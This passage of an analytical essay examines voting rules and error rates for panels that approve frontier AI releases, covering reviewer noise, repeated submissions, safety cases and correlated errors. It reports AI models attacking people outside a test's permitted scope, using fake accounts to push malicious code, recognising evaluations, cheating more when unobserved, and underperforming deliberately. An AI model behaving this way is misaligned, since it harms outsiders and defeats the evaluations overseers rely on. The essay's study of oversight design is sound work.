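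$$\frac{u\,C_A}{(1-u)\,C_R}\;\geq\;\frac{a}{1-b}\left(\frac{1-a}{b}\right)^{n-1}$$

Here $u$ is the share of submissions that are unsafe, $C_A$ is the cost of a false approval and $C_R$ is the cost of a false refusal. In the example, the right-hand side is $0.125 \times 4.5^4$, or about 51, and multiplying by nine gives 461.

If blocking a safe model costs £100 million, requiring unanimity is worth it only when releasing an unsafe one would do more than about £46 billion of damage. A model that gave real help to somebody building a biological weapon could easily do that much damage, but one that sometimes wrote insecure code probably wouldn't.

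The threshold is so high because the two rules differ only when the vote is four to one, and such a vote is strong evidence that the model is safe. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) shows how to measure that evidence by dividing the probability of the vote if the model is safe by its probability if the model is unsafe. For a four-to-one vote in favour, the ratio is about 51. If the odds of safety were nine to one before the vote, they are 461 to one after it, and blocking the model makes sense only if approving an unsafe model would do more than 461 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. For a three-to-two vote in favour, the ratio is only about 1.4, which is very weak evidence of safety.

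The case for unanimity weakens when reviewers get better at spotting unsafe models. If b falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the cost ratio needed to justify unanimity rises from 461 to about 6,600. Four yes votes from better reviewers are stronger evidence that a model is safe, so there is less reason to let one no override them. The case also weakens when fewer unsafe models reach the panel. If only one submission in a hundred is unsafe, perhaps because developers have already screened out other unsafe models, the required ratio in the original example rises to about 5,000.

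List mentions two reasons for a veto besides accuracy, which are to protect minorities and to make a decision legitimate by securing wide support for it. A government might want a veto over releases because its citizens bear the risk, even if its reviewers were no more accurate than anyone else's. Error rates can't settle whether bearing the risk entitles a government to a veto.

### Larger panels and Condorcet's theorem

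The French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known mathematical case for group decisions in 1785. His theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, assumes that voters make independent mistakes and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. The majority is then more likely to be right as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches certainty.

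The theorem is about majorities and does not extend to unanimity. In *A Note on the Condorcet Jury Theorem with Supermajority Voting Rules*, Fey (2001) proves that when a rule demands more than a majority, large groups become reliable only if the voters' average competence exceeds the share of votes required. Unanimity requires 100%, which average competence cannot exceed. Fey counts a failure to reach the required share as a wrong decision, whichever option is correct. On a release panel, however, failing to agree amounts to a refusal, which is the right answer if the model is unsafe. A very large panel that requires unanimity would therefore block nearly all unsafe models, but also nearly all safe ones. Fifteen reviewers like those in the running example would already block 79% of safe models.

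A larger panel can reduce both false approvals and false refusals if the voting rule changes with its size. According to Sah and Stiglitz, a panel becomes practically error-free as it grows if the required share of yes votes lies between b and 1 − a, here between 20% and 90%. Under a ten-of-fifteen rule, the false approval rate is about 0.01% and the false refusal rate about 0.2%, both lower than under unanimity with five reviewers. A developer that can add ten independent reviewers would do much better to require ten yes votes than all fifteen.

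Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2020), in *Accuracy of Verdicts under Different Jury Sizes and Voting Rules*, reach a similar conclusion using a model of criminal trials that accounts for the harm from wrongful convictions, wrongful acquittals and hung juries. They recommend either small juries that must be unanimous or large ones that need not be. The condition for unanimity above has the same implication. If one submission in ten is unsafe, a panel of two should require both approvals when a false approval is more than about five times as bad as a false refusal. A panel of four should require all four only when it is more than about 103 times as bad.

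Two approvers, as in Anthropic's ordinary procedure, look reasonable on this arithmetic, as do three or four if the possible harm is very large. But the figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, and people who read the same report may well make the same mistake. The figures also assume that reviewers vote the same way under every rule. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) shows that when jurors adjust their votes to the rule, errors vanish in large juries under every rule except unanimity.

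### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Economists found the same trade-off when they studied how organisations choose projects. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two extreme ways of arranging fallible decision-makers, and their 1988 paper added committees with any approval threshold in between. In a hierarchy, each level sees only the projects that the level below has approved, so a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, a project that one unit rejects can go to another, and a single approval is enough.

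A hierarchy of five levels makes the same errors as a unanimous committee of five, but it needs fewer reviews because it drops a project at the first no. In the running example, it would need about 3.8 reviews per model on average instead of 5. However, it takes longer because the reviews happen one after another. Sah and Stiglitz note that delay can reduce a project's value when competitors are racing to be first, as frontier AI developers are.

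Which arrangement is better depends largely on the projects. Looser approval becomes more favorable when most projects are good, and strict approval does when many are bad or the bad ones are very costly. Neither extreme is usually best, according to *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on the same model. Likewise, four-of-five was the best rule in the running example over a wide range of costs.

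Some evidence from real organisations also roughly fits the model. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) examined more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. It worked out each fund's decision structure from analysts' descriptions, and counted both the bad stocks the fund bought and the good ones it passed over. Funds that required more agreement bought fewer stocks, made fewer bad purchases and missed more good ones. This result is fairly impressive because share prices are so close to random that any effect of committee structure should be hard to detect. It supports the direction of the trade-off but not any particular error rates for reviewers of AI releases, whose task is very different.

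Sah and Stiglitz remark that an economy of many firms is roughly a polyarchy of hierarchies. The frontier AI industry fits that description because a dangerous capability reaches the public as soon as any one developer releases it. Suppose five developers each have an equally unsafe model, and each relies on a single reviewer who wrongly approves 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of them releases its model is 67%. If all five use unanimous panels of five, the chance falls to 0.16%. If only one developer does, it falls only to 59%. A company that adopts a strict rule alone therefore reduces the public's risk far less than it reduces its own error rate, but its safe models are still held up 41% of the time.

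### One hazard, one reviewer

So far, every reviewer could have noticed the danger. On a split-question panel, each reviewer judges a different area of risk, such as biology, cybersecurity or loss of control. Suppose a model is unsafe only because of its hacking ability, and only the cybersecurity reviewer can see this. That reviewer still wrongly approves with probability 0.2. There is no danger in the other four reviewers' areas, so each of them approves with probability 0.9.

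Under unanimity, the model is released only if all five reviewers approve, which has probability 0.2 × 0.9^4, or about 13%. If three approvals are enough, the probability is about 96%, because at least three of the other four reviewers nearly always approve, however the cybersecurity reviewer votes. If four are required, it is still 71%.

The false refusal rates are the same as before, since each reviewer still approves a completely safe model with probability 0.9. But if one submission in ten is unsafe, and each unsafe model has one hazard that only one reviewer can see, unanimity beats every laxer rule when a false approval is more than about five times as bad as a false refusal, compared with 461 times for the same-question panel.

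A four-to-one vote also means something different on each panel. About one in 460 models with that vote is unsafe on the same-question panel, compared with about one in six on the split-question panel if the five hazards are equally common. The biology reviewer's yes is not evidence against the cybersecurity reviewer's no, because the two answered different questions. Likewise, a yes from Anna's bank is not evidence that there is space on Ben's disk.

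The analogy with two-phase commit is strongest for a split-question panel, where each reviewer covers a separate part of the release, as each database covers its own part of a transaction. Nobody else on the panel can supply that reviewer's information. A release is safe only if every part is safe, so it makes sense to require every yes. If xAI's "risk owners" had vetoes, they would form a split-question panel, and a majority vote among them would be a poor way to decide. The four parties that must approve some of Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to a same-question panel, since they all judge the whole document.

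The two kinds of panel can overlap, because a reviewer may notice something outside their own field. Suppose a second reviewer also has an 80% chance of catching the hacking danger. A panel that requires unanimity then releases the model only about 3% of the time, but one that requires three of five votes still releases it 82% of the time. A majority vote reliably blocks release only if most of the panel can see the danger.

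The analogy is still imperfect, because a reviewer can be wrong about their own part. With one reviewer per hazard, nobody else checks the cybersecurity reviewer's judgment. The false approval rate is 13% rather than 20% only because, about a third of the time, another reviewer happens to refuse the model for a mistaken reason. Adding reviewers for other hazards would make it more likely that a mistaken refusal blocks a dangerous model, but it would also increase false refusals and wouldn't make anyone better at judging hacking.

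A better remedy is to put several reviewers on each hazard. Sah and Stiglitz describe a committee divided into subcommittees, each with its own approval threshold, where a project needs every subcommittee's approval. Suppose each of the five hazards has three reviewers, two of whom must approve, and the release needs a yes on every hazard. This takes ten more reviewers than the original panel, but the false approval rate falls from 13% to about 9% and the false refusal rate from 41% to 13%. Requiring all fifteen reviewers to approve would cut false approvals to about 0.2% but block 79% of safe models.

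Nuclear engineers combine the rules in much the same way. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes a common arrangement in which four switches, in two pairs, monitor the water level in a reactor. Either switch can trip its pair, but the reactor shuts down automatically only if both pairs trip, so one broken switch can't stop a healthy reactor. For separate hazards, the rule is strict. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two reactors planned in Texas, lists several dangerous conditions and requires a shutdown if any one of them occurs.

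## Votes based on judgement

In the arithmetic of errors, each reviewer had a fixed chance of being wrong, with no explanation of why reviewers go wrong. Calling human judgement nondeterministic is not an adequate explanation, because databases can be nondeterministic too, and people mean three different things by the word when they apply it to reviewers.

A reviewer may give different verdicts on the same file at different times, perhaps because they are tired or the previous file was alarming. Two reviewers may agree on every fact but apply different risk thresholds. If both put the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 500, the one who tolerates 1 in 100 approves the model, and the one who tolerates only 1 in 1,000 refuses it. Competent reviewers may also differ because the evidence does not yet settle the question.

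A dispute from October 2026 shows how careful reviewers could disagree about a release. During a July security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. Newer models behaved better in the investigations that followed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the newer models realise they are being tested. A reviewer who credits the training has a reason to approve the next model, while one who suspects test awareness has a reason to distrust its good results.

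Changes of mind and differences in threshold are judgement noise. They make the outcome depend on who reviews the model and on which day, which is hard to defend. Reasonable disagreement isn't noise, because the same people would vote the same way next week and could explain why. An institution can reduce noise by collecting more votes or agreeing on a threshold, but only new evidence resolves reasonable disagreement. Until that evidence arrives, somebody has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt.

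### Two committees for the same paper

Some of the best measurements of noise come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. In 2014 its programme chairs sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reanalyses that experiment. The 2021 chairs repeated it on a larger scale without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) gives the results for both years.

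| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| **The committees split** | **43 (25.9%)** | **203 (23.0%)** |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Splits expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

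The two committees did better than chance, but not by much. In 2021 each accepted about 200 of the 882 papers. A unanimity rule would have accepted 99, and a rule requiring only one approval would have accepted 302.

The 2021 chairs also asked the people in charge of the split papers what had happened, and received answers about 99 of the 203. Respondents called the paper borderline in 48% of the answers, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in 7%. Some splits were disagreements about how much a contribution was worth. In others, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

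A missed flaw is a different matter from a borderline score, because one of the two committees is simply right. The conference's rules allowed for this. A paper with one acceptance got in unless the other committee had found a "fatal flaw", and four papers failed on that ground. So a no from one committee worked as a veto only if it came with a specific and serious defect. (In two more cases the committees couldn't agree on whether the flaw was fatal.)

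Cortes and Lawrence tried to work out where the variation in 2014 came from. They split each score into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s score for paper $i$, $f_i$ is the quality on which reviewers agree, $b_j$ is the reviewer's general generosity or severity, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The estimated variances of $f_i$, $b_j$ and $\epsilon_{ij}$ were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. General severity, the closest thing here to a difference in threshold, explains less than a tenth of the variation, and personal opinion explains about as much as shared quality. Each reviewer scored a paper only once, so the data can't show how much of the personal opinion was a passing mood and how much was a settled, reasoned view.

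A smaller result from 2021, on papers that reviewers flagged for ethical concerns, is closer to a safety review. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the flags carried some information. Still, a developer who faced only one of these committees would have had a good chance of missing a concern that the other would have raised.

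### Ethics boards and repeated estimates

Hospitals and universities have boards that must approve research on people, and a study at many sites may need approval from each site's board. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes one low-risk study submitted for approval at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers had designed it to qualify for fast-track review. All the sites applied the same federal regulations, but ten granted fast-track review, 31 required a full review, one exempted the study although it didn't qualify for an exemption, and one rejected it as too risky. If the study had needed unanimous approval to run anywhere, that single rejection would have stopped it everywhere.

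Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) collected many such results in *Noise*, a book about unwanted variation in professional judgement. In one study, 208 American federal judges read the same 16 hypothetical cases and unanimously favoured prison in only three. The book distinguishes between differences in general severity (level noise), changes in one person's judgement from one occasion to the next (occasion noise) and people's stable reactions to particular cases (pattern noise). Some pattern noise might be better described as reasonable disagreement, if the person can give a reason that colleagues can't refute.

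Occasion noise is harder to measure, because people remember what they decided. Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007), whose work the book draws on, asked seven experienced software professionals to estimate, over three months, the effort needed for 60 tasks. Six of the tasks came up twice, and each person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average.

### AI judges

Developers already ask AI systems to review safety documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section in which its model Claude reviews the company's risk assessment. One might expect a program to be more consistent than a person, and researchers can test this by asking a model for the same review more than once, since it doesn't remember its earlier verdict unless somebody supplies it.

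*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as a judge to compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, with the model version fixed and the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. Repeating the comparison still changed the result between win, tie and loss on 21.2% of prompts. The overall score moved by only about a point because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, so the judge would have seemed stable to anyone who looked only at that score.

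The changes clustered around close calls, as they did at NeurIPS. When the judge had called a tie, a rerun changed the result 43% of the time, compared with about 5% for the clearest verdicts. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning, the judge's verdicts changed between runs on only 5.6% of prompts. But they differed from the reasoning judge's verdicts on 41.6%, mostly because the judge called many more ties without reasoning. Greater consistency therefore doesn't show that a judge is more accurate.

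Other recent work points the same way, with figures that depend heavily on the set-up:

| Study | What the researchers repeated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) | 50 identical comparisons, ten times each, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Verdicts flipped 6.4% of the time on average, and the judge wavered on 10 of the 50 |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) | Up to 50 trials on 29 tasks | On average, a majority of 11 votes was needed to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability |
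| *JudgeSense* (2026) | 880 reworded items, with 25 judges | Rewording lowered agreement on all four kinds of task, by a practically meaningful amount on two |

*Jagged Judges* (2026) tests whether a verdict changes when the question is repeated unchanged, and when the verdict is challenged with mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority or an invented consensus. The reason for a change matters when the party under review can answer back. A change after a good counterargument may be an improvement, but a change after an invented consensus is a weakness that a developer could exploit.

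Several of these judges are models from 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. In most of the tasks, the judges compared two answers, which is very different from deciding whether a model is safe to release.

### What carries over to a release review

The NeurIPS percentages don't apply to a release panel. NeurIPS had to choose among papers, and its reviewers were unpaid volunteers who judged novelty and interest as well as correctness. A release panel decides about one model at a time, can take weeks to do it and can ask for more tests. Its members might agree far more often than a conference committee does, but they might also agree less often, because they have to predict how strangers will use a new technology.

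The concentration of noise near the borderline probably does carry over. Reviewers will agree about a model that can barely write working code, and they would presumably agree about one that hands out weapon designs to anyone who asks. They will disagree mostly about models close to the threshold, which is a problem for frontier AI. As early as June 2025, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) warned in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that new models were approaching the thresholds their developers had set.

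Release reviewers can also agree with each other and be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if both committees chose papers by counting the references, they would agree and still be wrong. They found no correlation between the scores of accepted papers and their later citations, although the scores of rejected papers did predict citations to some extent. The reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones. Citations are a poor measure of quality, but release reviewers lack even that check, because nobody finds out how a refused model would have behaved in public.

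A developer could run the NeurIPS experiment on its own process by giving the same file to two review teams without telling either about the other. It could use old files instead of waiting for new releases. No developer appears to have published such an exercise. Noise is much easier to reduce with AI reviewers, because a panel can take the majority result of 11 runs instead of relying on one. However, this reduces only the variation between runs and won't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

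### Evidence that shifts

Even a perfectly consistent release reviewer has to rely on test results, and the same model can produce different results. The database at Ben's bank doesn't have this problem because it can directly check how much disk space is left.

When a model fails a test of dangerous ability, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found how to elicit it. An older commentary, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argues that no small team can elicit a model's abilities as thoroughly as the internet will after release, so thresholds have to assume that others will get further. Testers may also do too few runs to see a behaviour. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs in the AISI test. If that is its true rate, a tester who stopped after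 five runs would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no such actions. If a behaviour occurs once in a hundred runs, a tester needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reported this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

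The figure is striking, but a model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently. A model that also suspected a test in 96% of its ordinary work, and acted the same way throughout, would be easy to evaluate. Evaluation is harder when a model behaves differently under test than in use, and there is much less evidence about that. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in a test environment that invited cheating. The rate was 7% when the prompt included an extra line mentioning that the environment measured agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57% without the line to 53% with it.

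*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines some of Anthropic's own published figures. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, investigators who looked at the model's internal workings judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. For three earlier models, the share was between 32% and 36%. But cheema complains that the company offers little or no estimate of which way the choices shifted, or how far. A reviewer needs that estimate to decide how much weight to give a good result.

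A reviewer may learn almost nothing from a passed alignment test if an unsafe model can recognise the test. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe model passes 95% of the time and an unsafe model that doesn't recognise the test passes 30% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about 3.2. If the unsafe model recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass multiplies those odds by less than 1.1.

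Bad test results keep more of their value as evidence than good ones when a model may think it is in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend that evaluators treat misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. They recommend this partly because Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. They also found that it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A vote against release based on a failed test is therefore usually better founded than a vote for release based on a passed one, which gives the veto some support that the error calculation left out.

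Experts disagree on how to get better evidence. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies and wants to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research lab Transluce, objects that sampling real use doesn't let anyone anticipate problems. Each is right about the weakness of the other's approach. Two auditors could weigh these weaknesses differently and reach opposite verdicts on a release without either making a mistake.

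### Trying again

A database can freely retry a failed transaction because each vote reflects the current state of the machine. If Ben's bank votes no to Anna's transfer because its disk is full, it can vote yes on a later attempt once somebody has cleared space.

Repetition is much more dangerous with reviewers. If a panel approves an unsafe model with probability q, and its noise is fresh on every occasion, the chance that the unchanged model passes at least once in m attempts is

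$$1-(1-q)^m$$

In the example where only one of five reviewers could see a hacking danger, q was about 13% under unanimity. Over five attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.87^5, or about 50%. The table shows how quickly protection falls with repeated attempts for panels from the previous section.

| Panel and rule | One attempt | Two | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five can see the danger, all must approve | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.16% | 0.3% |
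| All five can see the danger, three must approve | 5.8% | 11% | 26% | 45% |
| **Only one can see the danger, all must approve** | **13%** | **24%** | **50%** | **75%** |

A developer can end up here without bad intentions. Under unanimity, the same panels refuse a completely safe model 41% of the time, so people who built a model and believe in it have good reason to think a refusal was a mistake. NeurIPS authors are in the same position, and Beygelzimer and colleagues advise them not to be too discouraged by a rejection. Resubmitting a paper does little harm, but if developers can resubmit models, a strict rule gradually becomes a very lax one, because a single lucky approval is enough.

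The formula assumes the worst case, in which every reviewer votes afresh on each attempt. Suppose instead that the cybersecurity reviewer's verdict is fixed, with a 20% chance of always missing the danger, while the other four still vote afresh. The model's chance on the first attempt is still 13%, but after five attempts it is only about 20%, because in the other 80% of cases the cybersecurity reviewer refuses every time. Replacing that reviewer before each attempt would bring the figure back up to about 50%. A resubmitted model should therefore go back to the people who refused it. For the same reason, the 14.9% from NeurIPS should not be used in the formula. It averages over hopeless papers and borderline ones, and resubmitting a hopeless paper doesn't improve its chances much.

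The obvious remedy is to require the developer, before a new vote, to state what has changed in the model, its safeguards or the evidence, and to explain how the change answers the objection. Reviewers would then have to give reasons for their objections, which a database participant never has to do. A cosmetic change shouldn't count, or the developer could retrain the model slightly to get another chance at approval. New evidence should include every test run, not just the last one, because a developer who repeats a test until it gives a good result is in effect resubmitting an unchanged model. A real change may not help either, since extra training might teach the model to behave well in one test without reducing the danger.

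If the panel wrongly refuses a safe model, allowing new evidence gives the developer another chance to get it approved. If the developer has no new evidence and the panel votes again anyway, the earlier votes should still count. For example, if four of five members approve in the first vote and all five approve in the second, nine of the ten votes are in favour, which may be enough to release a model under some rules but is not unanimous.

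### Thresholds and safety cases

Defenders of unanimous review can reasonably reply to much of this that reviewers needn't vote on a question as vague as whether a model is safe. The developer or a regulator can write down in advance what would count as too dangerous. Newman and colleagues describe such thresholds as among the few mechanisms that might lead a company to refuse a release. They want independent bodies to help set the thresholds, since a company that sets its own and also decides whether its model has crossed them provides very little check on itself.

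A written threshold turns "Is this model too good at hacking?" into something like "Does it complete at least 50 of these 100 tasks?" Two reviewers who run the same tests should get similar answers, whatever their personal tolerance for risk. People also make the hard judgement before they know which product it would delay.

Chance still affects results near the limit. Suppose a model's true success rate is 52%, just over the limit of 50%. On 100 tasks it will still score below 50 about 31% of the time, and if the developer may repeat the test five times and choose the best result, the chance rises to about 84%. Newman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety. If the model has to score below 40, it passes only about 0.6% of the time, but some models well under the real limit will also fail.

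Safety cases extend the idea to questions that no single score can answer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each case to a particular context of deployment, so an argument for offering a model as a service wouldn't cover publishing its weights. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* makes an argument of this kind for a frontier model. Its case on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) has eight main claims, some with several supporting claims. The structure is clear, but the report grades many of the claims in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", and one reviewer might take "somewhat unlikely" to mean 40% and another 20%. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security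 Report* (2026) likewise has a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of weapons risks.

How much of a release decision can become a check depends on the question:

| Question for the reviewers | Can it be a check? |
|---|---|
| Is this the version that the testers examined? | Yes |
| Are the weights on servers that meet the written security standard? | Yes |
| Is the monitoring switched on, with staff to respond? | Yes |
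| Does the model score below the limit on the agreed tests? | Mostly, with a margin and no free repeats |
| Did the safeguards withstand a given team for a given number of hours? | Yes for that team, but not for other attackers |
| Have the testers drawn out what the model can do? | **No** |
| Will the model behave in use as it did in the tests? | **No** |
| Do the benefits justify the remaining risk? | **No**, this is partly a question of values |

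When the questions put to a vote can be turned into checks, a unanimity rule is close to real two-phase commit, and a refusal is usually easy to confirm and fix. But in the 43 ethics reviews, people applied one written rule in four different ways, so a check should specify the procedure as well as the standard.

A safety case is still useful for questions that remain matters of judgement. A reviewer who votes no can point to the claim that failed, such as the claim that the model has no strong hidden capabilities. The developer then knows what new evidence to bring, and the panel can check for it at the next vote.

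## Reviewers who make the same mistake

Two databases can fail together, for example when a power cut stops the machines at both Anna's bank and Ben's bank. This doesn't corrupt the transfer, because a missing reply counts as a no. Reviewers who all trust the same misleading test report also fail together, but they all vote yes.

Multiplying the reviewers' error rates to get b^n, the chance that all n wrongly approve an unsafe model, works only if the second reviewer still has a 20% chance of missing the danger after the first has missed it. In practice, the first miss raises that chance above 20%, because the report may have left something out, the test everybody relies on may not work, or the danger may be hard to see. After four misses, the fifth reviewer's chance of missing it may be close to 100%.

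### A floor under the error rate

A simple model captures the effect. With probability c, something the reviewers have in common settles the matter, and they all return one shared verdict, which is as reliable as a single reviewer's. Otherwise they err independently. Under unanimity, the false approval rate is then

$$cb+(1-c)b^n$$

With c = 0.1, b = 0.2 and five reviewers, the false approval rate is about 2%, roughly 63 times the 0.03% expected if reviewers made mistakes independently. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, cb, which doesn't depend on n, so adding reviewers can't push the rate below cb. Doubling the panel to ten lowers false approvals only from 2.03% to 2.00%, but raises false refusals from 38% to 60%. Halving c would roughly halve false approvals.

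| Chance of a shared verdict (c) | False approval, 5 of 5 | False approval, 4 of 5 | False refusal, 5 of 5 | False refusal, 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.67% | 41% | 8.1% |
| 1% | 0.23% | 0.87% | 41% | 8.2% |
| **10%** | **2.0%** | **2.6%** | **38%** | **8.3%** |
| 30% | 6.0% | 6.5% | 32% | 8.7% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

If reviewers never share a verdict, a four-of-five rule releases 21 times as many unsafe models as unanimity. If 10% of verdicts are shared (c = 10%), it releases only 1.3 times as many, because both rules let a shared mistake through. Unanimity still blocks more than four times as many safe models. The cost ratio needed to justify unanimity over four-of-five is 461 in both cases, because it depends only on split votes, which in this model occur only when reviewers judge independently.

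The model may be too optimistic, because a shared verdict can be worse than a single reviewer's. If the developer's report hides the danger completely, everyone who relies on it approves, and the floor is c, or 10%. Shared mistakes harm a split-question panel, with one reviewer per hazard, much less, but only because nobody was double-checking those reviewers anyway.

### Twenty-seven programs

Software engineers once hoped to gain reliability by the same multiplication. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and a vote among the programs is supposed to override any one team's bug. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program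 that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million simulated cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and eight failed together in two cases. Several students had mishandled the same awkward geometry. Some different mistakes also caused failures on the same inputs.

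Supporters of the technique, including Algirdas Avižienis and colleagues at UCLA, objected that the students had worked under a looser process than serious developers would use, and that better methods would prevent most shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that the critics had misdescribed the experiment. They had claimed only that the assumption of independence was false for this problem. They didn't show that voting was useless. In their companion study of the same programs, groups of three that took a majority vote failed about 19 times less often, on average, than single programs. Multiplying the failure rates would have given a predicted improvement of several hundred times.

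A year before the experiment, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* that people who work separately can still make the same mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others for everybody. The same reasoning applies to release reviews. Suppose each reviewer misses the danger 5% of the time in four-fifths of unsafe models and 80% of the time in the rest. The average miss rate is still 20%, but five reviewers working separately would all approve 6.6% of unsafe models, almost all of them from the harder group. That is about 200 times the figure from multiplying the five average miss rates together. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them would be a hard case for any reviewer who relies on tests.

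### Different models, similar errors

A developer that uses AI reviewers from several companies may still find that they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, choosing among the wrong answers at random would produce a match a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

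The 60% is not an estimate of c, because two reviewers who are both wrong in a yes-or-no vote automatically agree. The relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same case. But the finding suggests that a developer who replaces weak AI reviewers with strong ones may lower b and raise c at the same time.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. It found too that AI judges favour models that resemble them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. Anthropic's use of Claude to review its own risk assessment is close to the extreme case, because the reviewer may be nearly the same system as the one under review. Claude may well find gaps in the argument, but its approval shouldn't count as an independent vote. Both studies cover models from 2025 or earlier,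 and neither asked models for verdicts on whether a system was safe to release.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

Human evaluators can share a blind spot because developers give them all the same thing to examine. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Adding more evaluators with the same late access would not have helped.

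Embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer, is an attempt to fix this. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for escalating concerns. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and on 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

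On paper the four reviewers are fairly diverse, and a flaw in one's methods needn't affect the others. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for the other three. METR is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. Goodfire is to analyse what happens inside the models, and Transluce is to review OpenAI's alignment tests.

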